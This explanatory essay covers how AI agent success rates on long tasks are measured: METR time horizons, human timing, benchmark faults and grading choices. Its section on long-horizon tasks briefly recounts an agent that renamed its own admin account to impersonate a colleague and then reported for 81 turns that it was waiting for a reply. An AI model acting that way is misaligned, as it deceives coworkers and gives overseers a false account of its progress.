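# Measuring AI Success Rates on Long, Open-Ended Tasks, and What the Trends Can Support

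## What a success rate on long tasks measures

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, over many steps. Evaluators measure agents by giving them tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days and counting how many they finish. Success rates are rising fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. Forecasts of AI progress, safety decisions at AI companies and arguments about job automation all draw on percentages like these. Each percentage depends on the collection of tasks as well as the agent, and a different collection can give a very different figure for the same agent.

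### Agents, runs and task suites

The software around a model is called its scaffold or harness. It passes the task to the model, carries out the commands the model proposes, returns the results, and manages memory and retries. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, while *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the model and the harness together. The wider sense suits measurement better because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, as Chen and colleagues found repeatedly in the literature. Publishing a success rate under the model's name alone therefore leaves out part of the system that produced it.

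A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from a fixed starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Papers also call a run an episode, sample or trajectory. Two runs at the same task can end differently because a model's outputs are partly random, and a small early difference can change what the agent does later.

Evaluators compare agents on a fixed set of tasks called a task suite. The success rate is the share of runs that the evaluator judges successful, averaged over a stated set of tasks. Success is usually all or nothing. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) defines it as meeting every evaluation criterion for the task, so a program that does nine-tenths of its job gets no credit.

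### Long-horizon and open-ended

Writers on agents often use these two words together, as if both meant "hard and realistic". They name separate properties.

A task is long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state and recovering from errors over many steps. State is what later steps rely on from earlier ones, such as changed files, facts learned and decisions made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in nearly this way and illustrates it with a log from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else, then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a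 reply. Nothing in the task was technically difficult. The run failed because the agent never corrected an early mistake that every later step depended on.

The same researchers traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide the work. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the failure. These percentages need some caution because an AI model, Claude, annotated the logs, with one reader per log. The sample also included only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch an early error and repair it.

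Counting steps is a poor way to identify long-horizon tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps failing and retrying can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty, so the observed length of a run partly reflects the agent's mistakes. The total amount of work is no better as a guide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs the best-known measurements of this kind. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up and work in parallel. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

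A task is open-ended when many different results would be acceptable. Thinking of a title for an article is open-ended but takes minutes. Tracing a fault through a large system can take days, but it is less open-ended because a particular test determines whether the work succeeded. Investigating a loosely posed research question and writing up the findings is both long and open-ended. Length makes runs expensive and gives errors time to build up, while open-endedness makes it hard to judge whether a run succeeded. Open-endedness comes in degrees. Many different patches can fix the same bug, and tests can check any of them, but no test suite can determine whether a research plan is good.

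The terminology varies here too. Xu and colleagues use "work openness" for how much of the task's surroundings the agent has to discover, such as which files matter, which rules apply, and who may approve what. By their definition, a question whose answer is somewhere on the web is fairly open even though it has only one correct answer, because the agent must find the source.

Most of the evidence on long tasks comes from tasks that are not very open-ended. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate, and warns that most jobs do not consist of such tasks.

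### Human time

Evaluators describe the size of a task by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete it. A two-hour task in METR's suite is roughly one that a capable new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project could finish in two hours.

Human time measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and need to look up less. So an agent that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks can't necessarily run unattended for two hours. Running time also doesn't show how much an agent has done. The agent in the simulated company ran for 22 minutes and accomplished nothing, and an agent that runs for two days has not necessarily completed a task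 that would take a person two days.

Some published figures do measure running time, and readers can mistake them for measures of difficulty. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026), which preceded a November report of the same title, gives a figure of 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor in the company's research organization as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever the result, so even an agent stuck in a loop would add to the total. The figure shows how heavily researchers were using agents.

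Human time is also only a proxy for how hard a task is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted the relation between the two on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

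Other human measures of difficulty can track how hard a task is for a model even less closely. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of evaluation guidance from the US standards agency, covers a set of science questions that their writers had labeled by difficulty. Those labels correlated only weakly with how hard the questions were for 22 language models.

### An average over a stated mix of tasks

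For one agent and one way of judging success, every task x has some chance p(x) that a single run succeeds. Let w(x) be the weight of the task, meaning how often it comes up in the collection of interest, with all the weights adding up to 1. The success rate is then

S = Σ w(x) · p(x),

the sum running over all the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write it in this form and give a small case. An agent has a 20% chance on a task that comes up three times in four and an 80% chance on a task that comes up one time in four, so its success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. The chances come from the agent and the judging. The weights come from whoever assembled the tasks.

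Suppose an agent solves 90% of short tasks, 60% of hour-long tasks and 20% of day-long tasks, and two evaluators test it on suites with different proportions of each.

| Tasks | Agent's success rate | Share of suite A | Points added in A | Share of suite B | Points added in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 70% | 63 | 20% | 18 |
| Hour-long | 60% | 20% | 12 | 30% | 18 |
| Day-long | 20% | 10% | 2 | 50% | 10 |
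| Whole suite | | | **77%** | | **46%** |

Both columns describe the same agent, but one evaluator could truthfully report that it completes more than three-quarters of its tasks, and the other that it completes fewer than half.

The mix of task lengths also determines how much an improvement changes the score. If the agent's success rate on day-long tasks doubles to 40%, its score rises by 2 points on suite A, to 79%, and by 10 points on suite B, to 56%. The mix can even change which of two agents ranks higher. A second agent that solves 95% of short tasks, 70% of hour-long tasks and 5% of day-long tasks would score 81% on suite A, above the first agent's original 77%, but 42.5% on suite B, below the first agent's original 46%.

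*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that any score depending only on the mean gives the same mark to agents with quite different strengths and cannot predict performance when task difficulty changes. It proposes looking at how success falls as difficulty rises. In the example, a reader can use the three separate rates, but not the 77% alone, to work out the average for any other mix of the same kinds of task, including the mix in their own job.

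Splitting tasks by length only partly solves the problem, because an agent's success rate can still vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent built on the model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average in that band was near 50%, but it did not have an even chance on each task, and retrying would not have helped a user whose task was among the consistent failures. Success also depends on the kind of work. In OpenAI's November figures, estimated success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

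An evaluator also has to decide which set of tasks the success rate should describe. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show a difference in generalized accuracy. With enough runs per task, an evaluator can estimate the rate on a fixed suite to any precision, but those runs don't show how the agent would do on tasks outside the suite. Milletarì and Kundu also note that no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

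### Two sources of success rates

Some success rates come from task suites that evaluators build. Every agent faces the same tasks, so comparisons between agents are fair, but how much each kind of task counts toward the rate reflects what the evaluators were able to write and score. METR's suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in proportions that don't match anyone's actual work.

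Other success rates, including OpenAI's, come from records of everyday work that people give to agents. These tasks are real and weighted by actual use, but the evaluator cannot control which tasks appear and must estimate afterwards how long each would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded.

Estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much benchmark results and usage records can differ. METR estimated from its task suite that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours. The January 2026 Economic Index report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied conversations that mostly involved Sonnet 4.5. It put the corresponding length at around 3.5 hours in records from Anthropic's programming interface, which mainly businesses use, and around 19 hours in its consumer app. Anthropic attributes the gap partly to users who break a large job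 into steps and correct the model along the way, and partly to selection, since people bring tasks they expect to work. Some of the gap may also come from the judging, because Claude itself estimated both success and human time. Selection can also distort a trend, because if people give a better model harder work, the success rate in the records can stay flat while the model improves.

### Why evaluators grade tasks by human time

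A fixed test is informative only while agents pass some but not all of it. AI benchmarks have tended to stay in that range for only a year or two before the strong models all score near the top. Evaluators then need a new test, whose percentages have no fixed relation to the old ones. Forecasting the benchmark scores of models several years away was nearly impossible because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

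Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also argued, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, that the real-world meaning of a benchmark score was unclear even when the score was informative. They placed tasks from several sources on one scale, the time each task takes a human, and reported an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Because every suite uses the same units of time, an evaluator can add harder tasks without starting a new scale.

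The scale still requires tasks at its upper end, and the supply keeps running short. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger version as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the skills that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Extending the scale means writing tasks that would take a skilled person days, and either paying people to do them while timed or relying on estimates of how long they would take.

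## Choosing the tasks and timing people on them

Before running any agent, METR chooses the tasks and determines how long each one takes a person. An error in either step affects every later figure, because a time horizon expresses an agent's success in terms of how long tasks take people.

### What counts as one task

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work, so a thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. For the same reason, it doesn't count searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts as a long task. Without this rule, an evaluator could build tasks of any length by joining short ones, and success on them would show only that the agent can do short tasks.

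For the original 2025 measurements, Kwa and colleagues took 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. GPT-3 failed every HCAST task, so METR wrote a third collection of 66 single-step tasks, lasting 1 to 30 seconds, to extend the trend back to the models of 2019 and 2020. Five examples show the range:

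| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a trading simulator for a graphics processor, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

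METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and repaired or dropped some that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring.

Many benchmark authors keep the questions that current models get wrong, which makes the models look worse compared with people. METR instead chose HCAST tasks to test economically useful skills, and its staff wrote the very short tasks without trying any model on them. Some selection based on model ability remains, however. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, acknowledges in a note METR published nine months later that the organization mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two.

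In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, the METR researcher who managed HCAST's development, gives three reasons for the suite's focus on software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The catastrophic risks METR is studying depend on these skills, AI developers concentrate on them, and a program can check the results. He accepts that because developers concentrate on these skills, the figures will overstate what agents can do in fields that developers have neglected.

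### Making a task self-contained

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. People and agents receive the same instructions and work in the same computing environment. METR had someone complete each task in the 2025 suite at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient.

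METR tries to remove the need for context, meaning information that experienced employees use but that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts wouldn't have. Someone who maintains software remembers its earlier bugs, knows where things are in the code, and can judge whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A task that depended on such knowledge would be unfair to an outsider, whether human or AI.

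Kwa and colleagues name five other ways self-contained tasks differ from ordinary work: a program does the scoring, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the environment mostly stays the same until the agent acts. Cost partly explains these differences, because if one mistake could ruin an eight-hour task, METR would have to pay for many ruined attempts to get a few usable times.

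### Timing people

METR wants to know how long a task takes someone who might plausibly do it for a living. Rein points out that timing randomly chosen people would not measure this well. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and discards HCAST attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

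Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, which rejects the whole measurement, quotes the recruitment and pay terms for HCAST. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. The fastest person received a further bonus at the full rate. On a task averaging four hours, someone paid $80 an hour would get $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest.

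Witkin argues that hourly pay rewards people for working slowly and so inflates the times. In the four-hour example, an extra hour earns $80, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of winning the speed bonus by less than a quarter. People who don't expect to be fastest therefore do have an incentive to work slowly. But Kwa and colleagues say the payments also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Nobody has published a comparison with a different pay scheme, so the net effect is unknown.

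The other two collections needed different procedures. METR's own employees did the very short tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds, which would distort the timing of a two-second task. On RE-Bench, METR gave people a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. METR then used the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours as the threshold an agent had to reach.

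### Why only successes count

In the 2025 data, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR leaves the failures out when it calculates human times. To use them properly, it would have to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent, which would take more attempts than it could afford. People also failed for reasons that don't apply to an agent, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong specialty.

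Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose half the people who try a task finish in about five hours and the other half are still stuck after eight. The recorded time is five hours, although a typical person needs longer. Often fewer than half the attempts at METR's longer tasks succeed, so Kwa and colleagues think the recorded times for those tasks are probably too low, as are the time horizons of the models that can do them. They also calculated a time horizon for the people, using the same method as for agents, and got about 1.5 hours, even though METR was paying for up to eight hours of work per task. They consider this figure artificially low because so many of the failures came from the payment scheme.

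Rein's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a further problem with timing only the people who succeed. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation may take no longer for somebody who knows how. Far fewer people can solve the equation, but that difference would not appear in the recorded times. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Other benchmarks already test models on problems that fewer and fewer people can solve, and models did well on those while still failing at mundane jobs such as booking a flight. The time competent people take is closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires, though Rein called this reasoning speculative.

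METR combines the times from successful attempts with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the ordinary average is 3 hours 40 minutes and the geometric mean is about 2 hours 30 minutes. The geometric mean reduces the influence of the few people who take far longer than the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that it also predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. Using ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25%, according to Kwa's METR note.

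### When there is no usable human time

People typically made about four attempts at each task, and sometimes too few attempts succeeded to give a valid time. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate instead for 29% of the 228 tasks. In the 2025 suite, the researchers based such estimates on informal test runs and on similar tasks that had been timed. Rein thought METR had only an estimate for one of its hard cybersecurity tasks. The task is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing a file's fingerprint. Solving it requires knowing the published attacks on MD5 and adapting one.

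These estimates are rough. Alexander Barry, who has analyzed the data for METR, recalled hearing that only about 60% of estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured time, for tasks that had both. This is a second-hand recollection, not a published result.

Time estimates that are biased for only some task lengths distort a trend more than random errors do. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example in another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators had estimated how long various software bugs would take to fix. METR's contractors attempted four bugs labeled "under 15 minutes" and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two bugs labeled "1 to 4 hours" took between two and three hours. Six bugs are a small sample, but they suggest that the annotators underestimated the easy bugs and got the harder ones about right. That would make weak models' horizons look too short and progress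 look too fast. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, and the researchers suspect the annotations explain part of the gap.

METR's own estimates of task length are concentrated among the long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, gives this as one reason why horizons for the latest models are much noisier than those from 2025. Kwa's METR note credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the related warning that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

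### A newcomer's two hours

METR times people who work in the right profession but have never seen the project. To find out how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the repository's maintainers with outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer fixed one missing-file error in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Another issue took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's patch still needed changes before it was usable.

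The researchers also ran three models from 2024 on these issues. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. The simplest job for a maintainer, adding comments across ten Python files, took less than five minutes. The same job took a contractor 93 minutes, and no model completed it in about 30 attempts. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a working codebase.

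If the same ratios held everywhere, a task with a human time of two hours would take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes. The gap on METR's suite should be smaller, because METR designed its tasks, unlike the repository issues, to need little context. But some overhead remains. When METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts, they saw people spend more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between 25% and 75% of the time. This fixed overhead may be one reason why human time predicts difficulty for a model so poorly on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

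A horizon measured in newcomers' time is the right comparison for a manager who would otherwise hire a freelancer, but it overstates the agent's usefulness when the alternative is to give the job to the person who built the system.

### How far timing errors move the results

Multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every model's horizon by that factor. If all the recorded times are twice what they should be, a model with a reported four-hour horizon really has a two-hour one. The ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time, which depends only on these ratios.

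In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how well this holds with METR's data. METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. The reanalysis replaced those times with uncertain ones to account for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks for which METR had only an estimate. It then calculated how this uncertainty affected the horizons and the doubling time.

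The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, so a two-hour horizon would become roughly 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 55 minutes. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

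Stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones. This bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to examine it. It would change the ratios between task lengths, and therefore the estimated doubling time. Suppose the best models' horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in 21 months, which is three doublings, or one every 7 months. If the 8-hour tasks would take the people who did the easy tasks 16 hours, there were four doublings, or one about every 5 months.

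Witkin suspects a bias in the opposite direction. Many of METR's contractors were experienced engineers working outside their specialty, and specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, where there is little time to save. If so, correcting for this would reduce the measured lengths of the long tasks and lengthen the doubling time. We can't tell from the published times which of these biases is larger.

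There is a limit to how much either could distort the long-run trend. Kwa points out in a METR note that the suite's task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Misestimating the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two adds or removes one doubling in 13, an error of about 8%. Over a short recent period of three doublings, the same mistake changes the result by a third, which is why Cunningham warns about the acceleration in 2025 and not the trend since 2019.

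Witkin also objected that METR's confidence intervals ignored uncertainty in the human times, which he expected to be enormous. The 14% widening suggests that ordinary noise in the times adds fairly little. Witkin's other complaint was that a few people recruited through METR's contacts don't represent software engineers in general. Reanalyzing the same people's times can't address that, because it can't show how other people would have done. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, treats the human times as known because its author lacked some of the raw data, so its intervals are too narrow, as the author notes.

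### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also tried to measure how much the messiness of their tasks matters. Three raters checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features of difficult real work, including irreversible mistakes, a need for real-time coordination, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

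Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, by about 8 percentage points for each additional feature that made a task messy. But on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves of the suite. The researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

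The list of features is biased against the models of that time because the researchers chose features they expected to cause trouble. Such expectations can be wrong. In one experiment, they took a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names, and removed the report's name from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had called the document the "AR report" when its name was "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing, and guessed. Without a name, it searched more broadly.

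No model in the analysis succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, since METR itself regarded the messier tasks as closer to real engineering work. This is a good objection to reading the 2025 horizons as a measure of what agents could do in an ordinary job. But the 30% figure also has problems as a main result. Messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer, so the figure mixes the effects of messiness and length. Success rates on the messier tasks that take less than an hour had risen by 40 points, so the best models must already have been above 30% on those. A single success rate also cannot show how fast agents are improving, which was the paper's main question. Even the messier half was tidy compared with producing a research paper, though, so success on real projects could have been lower still.

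Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers to some tasks in training. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks that METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public task descriptions. Memorized answers would inflate success rates on some tasks more than others. Readers responded that other benchmarks show similar trends. Witkin replied on Transformer, the site that published the essay, that many of those benchmarks rely on guessed human times and that AI companies train heavily for all of them.

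In a METR note, Kwa responds to critics in general, without naming Witkin. Kwa accepts much of the criticism, agreeing that the tasks are tidier and need less context than real work, that the horizon of any particular model is imprecise, and that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Kwa still defends the finding that the horizon on software and research tasks has doubled every six to seven months over the long run, and the straightforward extrapolation of that rate to a one-month horizon around 2030. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports Kwa on the stability of the doubling time, except for the bias it could not test. Neither the note nor the reanalysis shows that agents improve at the same rate on work messier than anything in the suite.

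The messiness scores are out of date because they describe models released by the first half of 2025, when the best had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. By March 2026, Cotra was citing an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have followed, so the 30% ceiling doesn't show how well current agents handle messy work.

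## Deciding what counts as success

METR's tasks are tidier than real work partly because a program has to score them. Evaluators can also give partial credit, write lists of criteria for a person or a model to apply, or ask the people who would use the work whether they would accept it. The same work can succeed under one method and fail under another, so readers need to know how the evaluator graded the runs before they interpret a success rate.

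### Hidden tests

Most coding benchmarks run a set of tests on the agent's finished program. The agent sees the task description but not the tests, so it can't hard-code the expected answers. Tests run quickly, apply the same criteria to every agent, and need no human judgment. Evaluators can also reuse them for each new model.

Many of these tests come from the history of real software. In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, an agent tries to make a change that developers once made to a project, and its version must pass tests for the new feature. The developers wrote such tests to check one particular change, not every acceptable way of making it. Some tests are therefore too strict, and correct solutions fail because the tests depend on details that the task description never mentions. Others are too lax and let incomplete solutions pass.

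OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed twice, once by AI agents whose findings a researcher checked, and once by five software engineers per task. The AI-assisted review flagged 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers flagged 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

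The best models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the sound ones, so at least about ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Lax tests may explain some of those passes. Lax tests are hard to notice because people have little reason to investigate a run that passes. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

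Repairing a benchmark can show how much overly strict tests, mismatched tests and other faults affect scores. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, corrected 28 of them in May. One task's instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests accepted only output in Spark SQL, another database language. Nine tasks relied on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight gave agents too few computing resources for at least one valid approach. Claude Opus 4.6, run in the Claude Code harness, scored about 12 percentage points higher after the corrections.

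Faults like these distort agents' scores more than their rankings. Buchanan, Linderman and Re's *Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents on the old and corrected versions and found almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means the same order. A developer could therefore have used the faulty version fairly safely to choose between two agents, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know what share of the tasks agents can do.

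Repairs also make scores harder to compare over time, because a rise caused by correcting a test can be mistaken for progress. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show how each change affects existing results. A change to the task or the agent's environment requires running the agents again. A change to the grader alone requires only re-scoring the old runs, and a change to the documentation leaves the old scores valid.

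Testing a task can reveal some faults before any agent is scored. The data company Snorkel AI requires that a task's reference solution score 1.0 and that doing nothing score 0.0. It also tries each task on leading agents, because a task that none of them solves may be unfair rather than hard.

### Pass marks and partial credit

Instead of grading a task all or nothing, an evaluator can give partial credit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each task into subtasks so that the score shows how far the agent got. Their 46 tasks include reproducing experiments, repairing scientific software and playing long games. A grading program inspects the files and outputs that the agent leaves behind and gives each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1. The score for the whole task is the weighted average

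R = Σ wₖ · rₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of the subtask. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal sometimes counts for more. An agent that completes three of four equally weighted subtasks and gets 0.6 on the last has a score of 0.9.

To turn these scores into a success rate, the evaluator has to choose a pass mark. Li and colleagues use 0.95. The October 2026 version of their paper covers 17 models with one run per task, 782 runs in all, and its figures show what other marks would have done:

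| Pass mark | Runs that pass | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25 | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.85 | 118 | 15.1% |
| 0.75 | 140 | 17.9% |
| 0.5 | 223 | 28.5% |

Every row uses the same runs, but the success rate at the lowest pass mark is nine times the rate at the highest. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of tasks with a pass mark of 0.95 and 19.6% with a pass mark of 1.0. None of the 17 models is from the Claude or GPT-6 families, so these scores don't show what the strongest current agents can do.

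A pass mark slightly below 1.0 makes sense when the task is to reproduce a measurement and a small numerical difference doesn't matter, but less sense when the missing 5% is the part a user needs. A single mark for a whole suite treats these cases alike. The agent also has to know what score to aim for. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on the organization's work, mentions cases from January 2026 in which evaluations penalized agents that had correctly aimed for the score stated in their instructions.

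The average score R doesn't require choosing a pass mark, and it can reveal progress that a success rate hides. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks at a mark of 0.95, but five of its runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, including one at 0.94. At a mark of 1.0, ten of the 17 models tie at zero, though their average scores differ. But an average of 0.5 could mean that an agent finishes half its tasks or that it gets halfway through all of them, and an agent that never finishes a task might be useless.

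The two measures can also rank agents differently. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for professional tasks, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with an average score of 77.4% and a pass rate of 45.9%. Further down, GPT-6 Astra has a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (73.1% against 71.6%) but a slightly lower pass rate (42.6% against 43.4%).

Partial credit helps evaluators see why runs fail. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues sorted 660 failed runs by how they ended. In 518, the agent was still working when its 90-minute limit expired. In 14, the agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75, apparently treating the task as finished. The researchers plausibly attribute these early stops to poor self-checking, but seven models stopped on the same task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Evaluators would have to read that task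 to tell whether the models all missed the same thing or the instructions left the remaining requirement unclear.

### Written criteria

No program can fully check work such as a tax memo, so an evaluator can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have a person or a model decide whether the work meets each one. A rubric can cover anything its writers can put into words, including documentation and the quality of an argument.

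Rubrics need pass marks too, and a high mark on a long list of criteria will produce low pass rates even for fairly good work. On *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work made by the data company Surge AI, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts at a mark of 95%. This doesn't mean that the model can do only a tenth of the work. Suppose a task has 20 equally weighted criteria and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%, but it passes only 39% of the time with a 95% mark, which allows one miss, and 12% of the time if it has to meet all 20. Real failures tend to come in clusters, so actual pass rates won't follow this calculation exactly.

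A rubric can go wrong because its writers left out something important, which shows when high-scoring work turns out to be unusable. A judge can also misapply it, which shows when two judges disagree about the same work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives some idea of how often judges disagree, although its reviewers were judging tasks, not agents' work. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the fault categories flagged by the AI-assisted review in 74% of cases, and the engineers marked more tasks as broken overall. A model judge's scores also depend on its version and prompt. Terminal-Bench treats an adjustment to a judge as a change to the grader, so old runs need to be rescored.

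### Passing the tests and being usable

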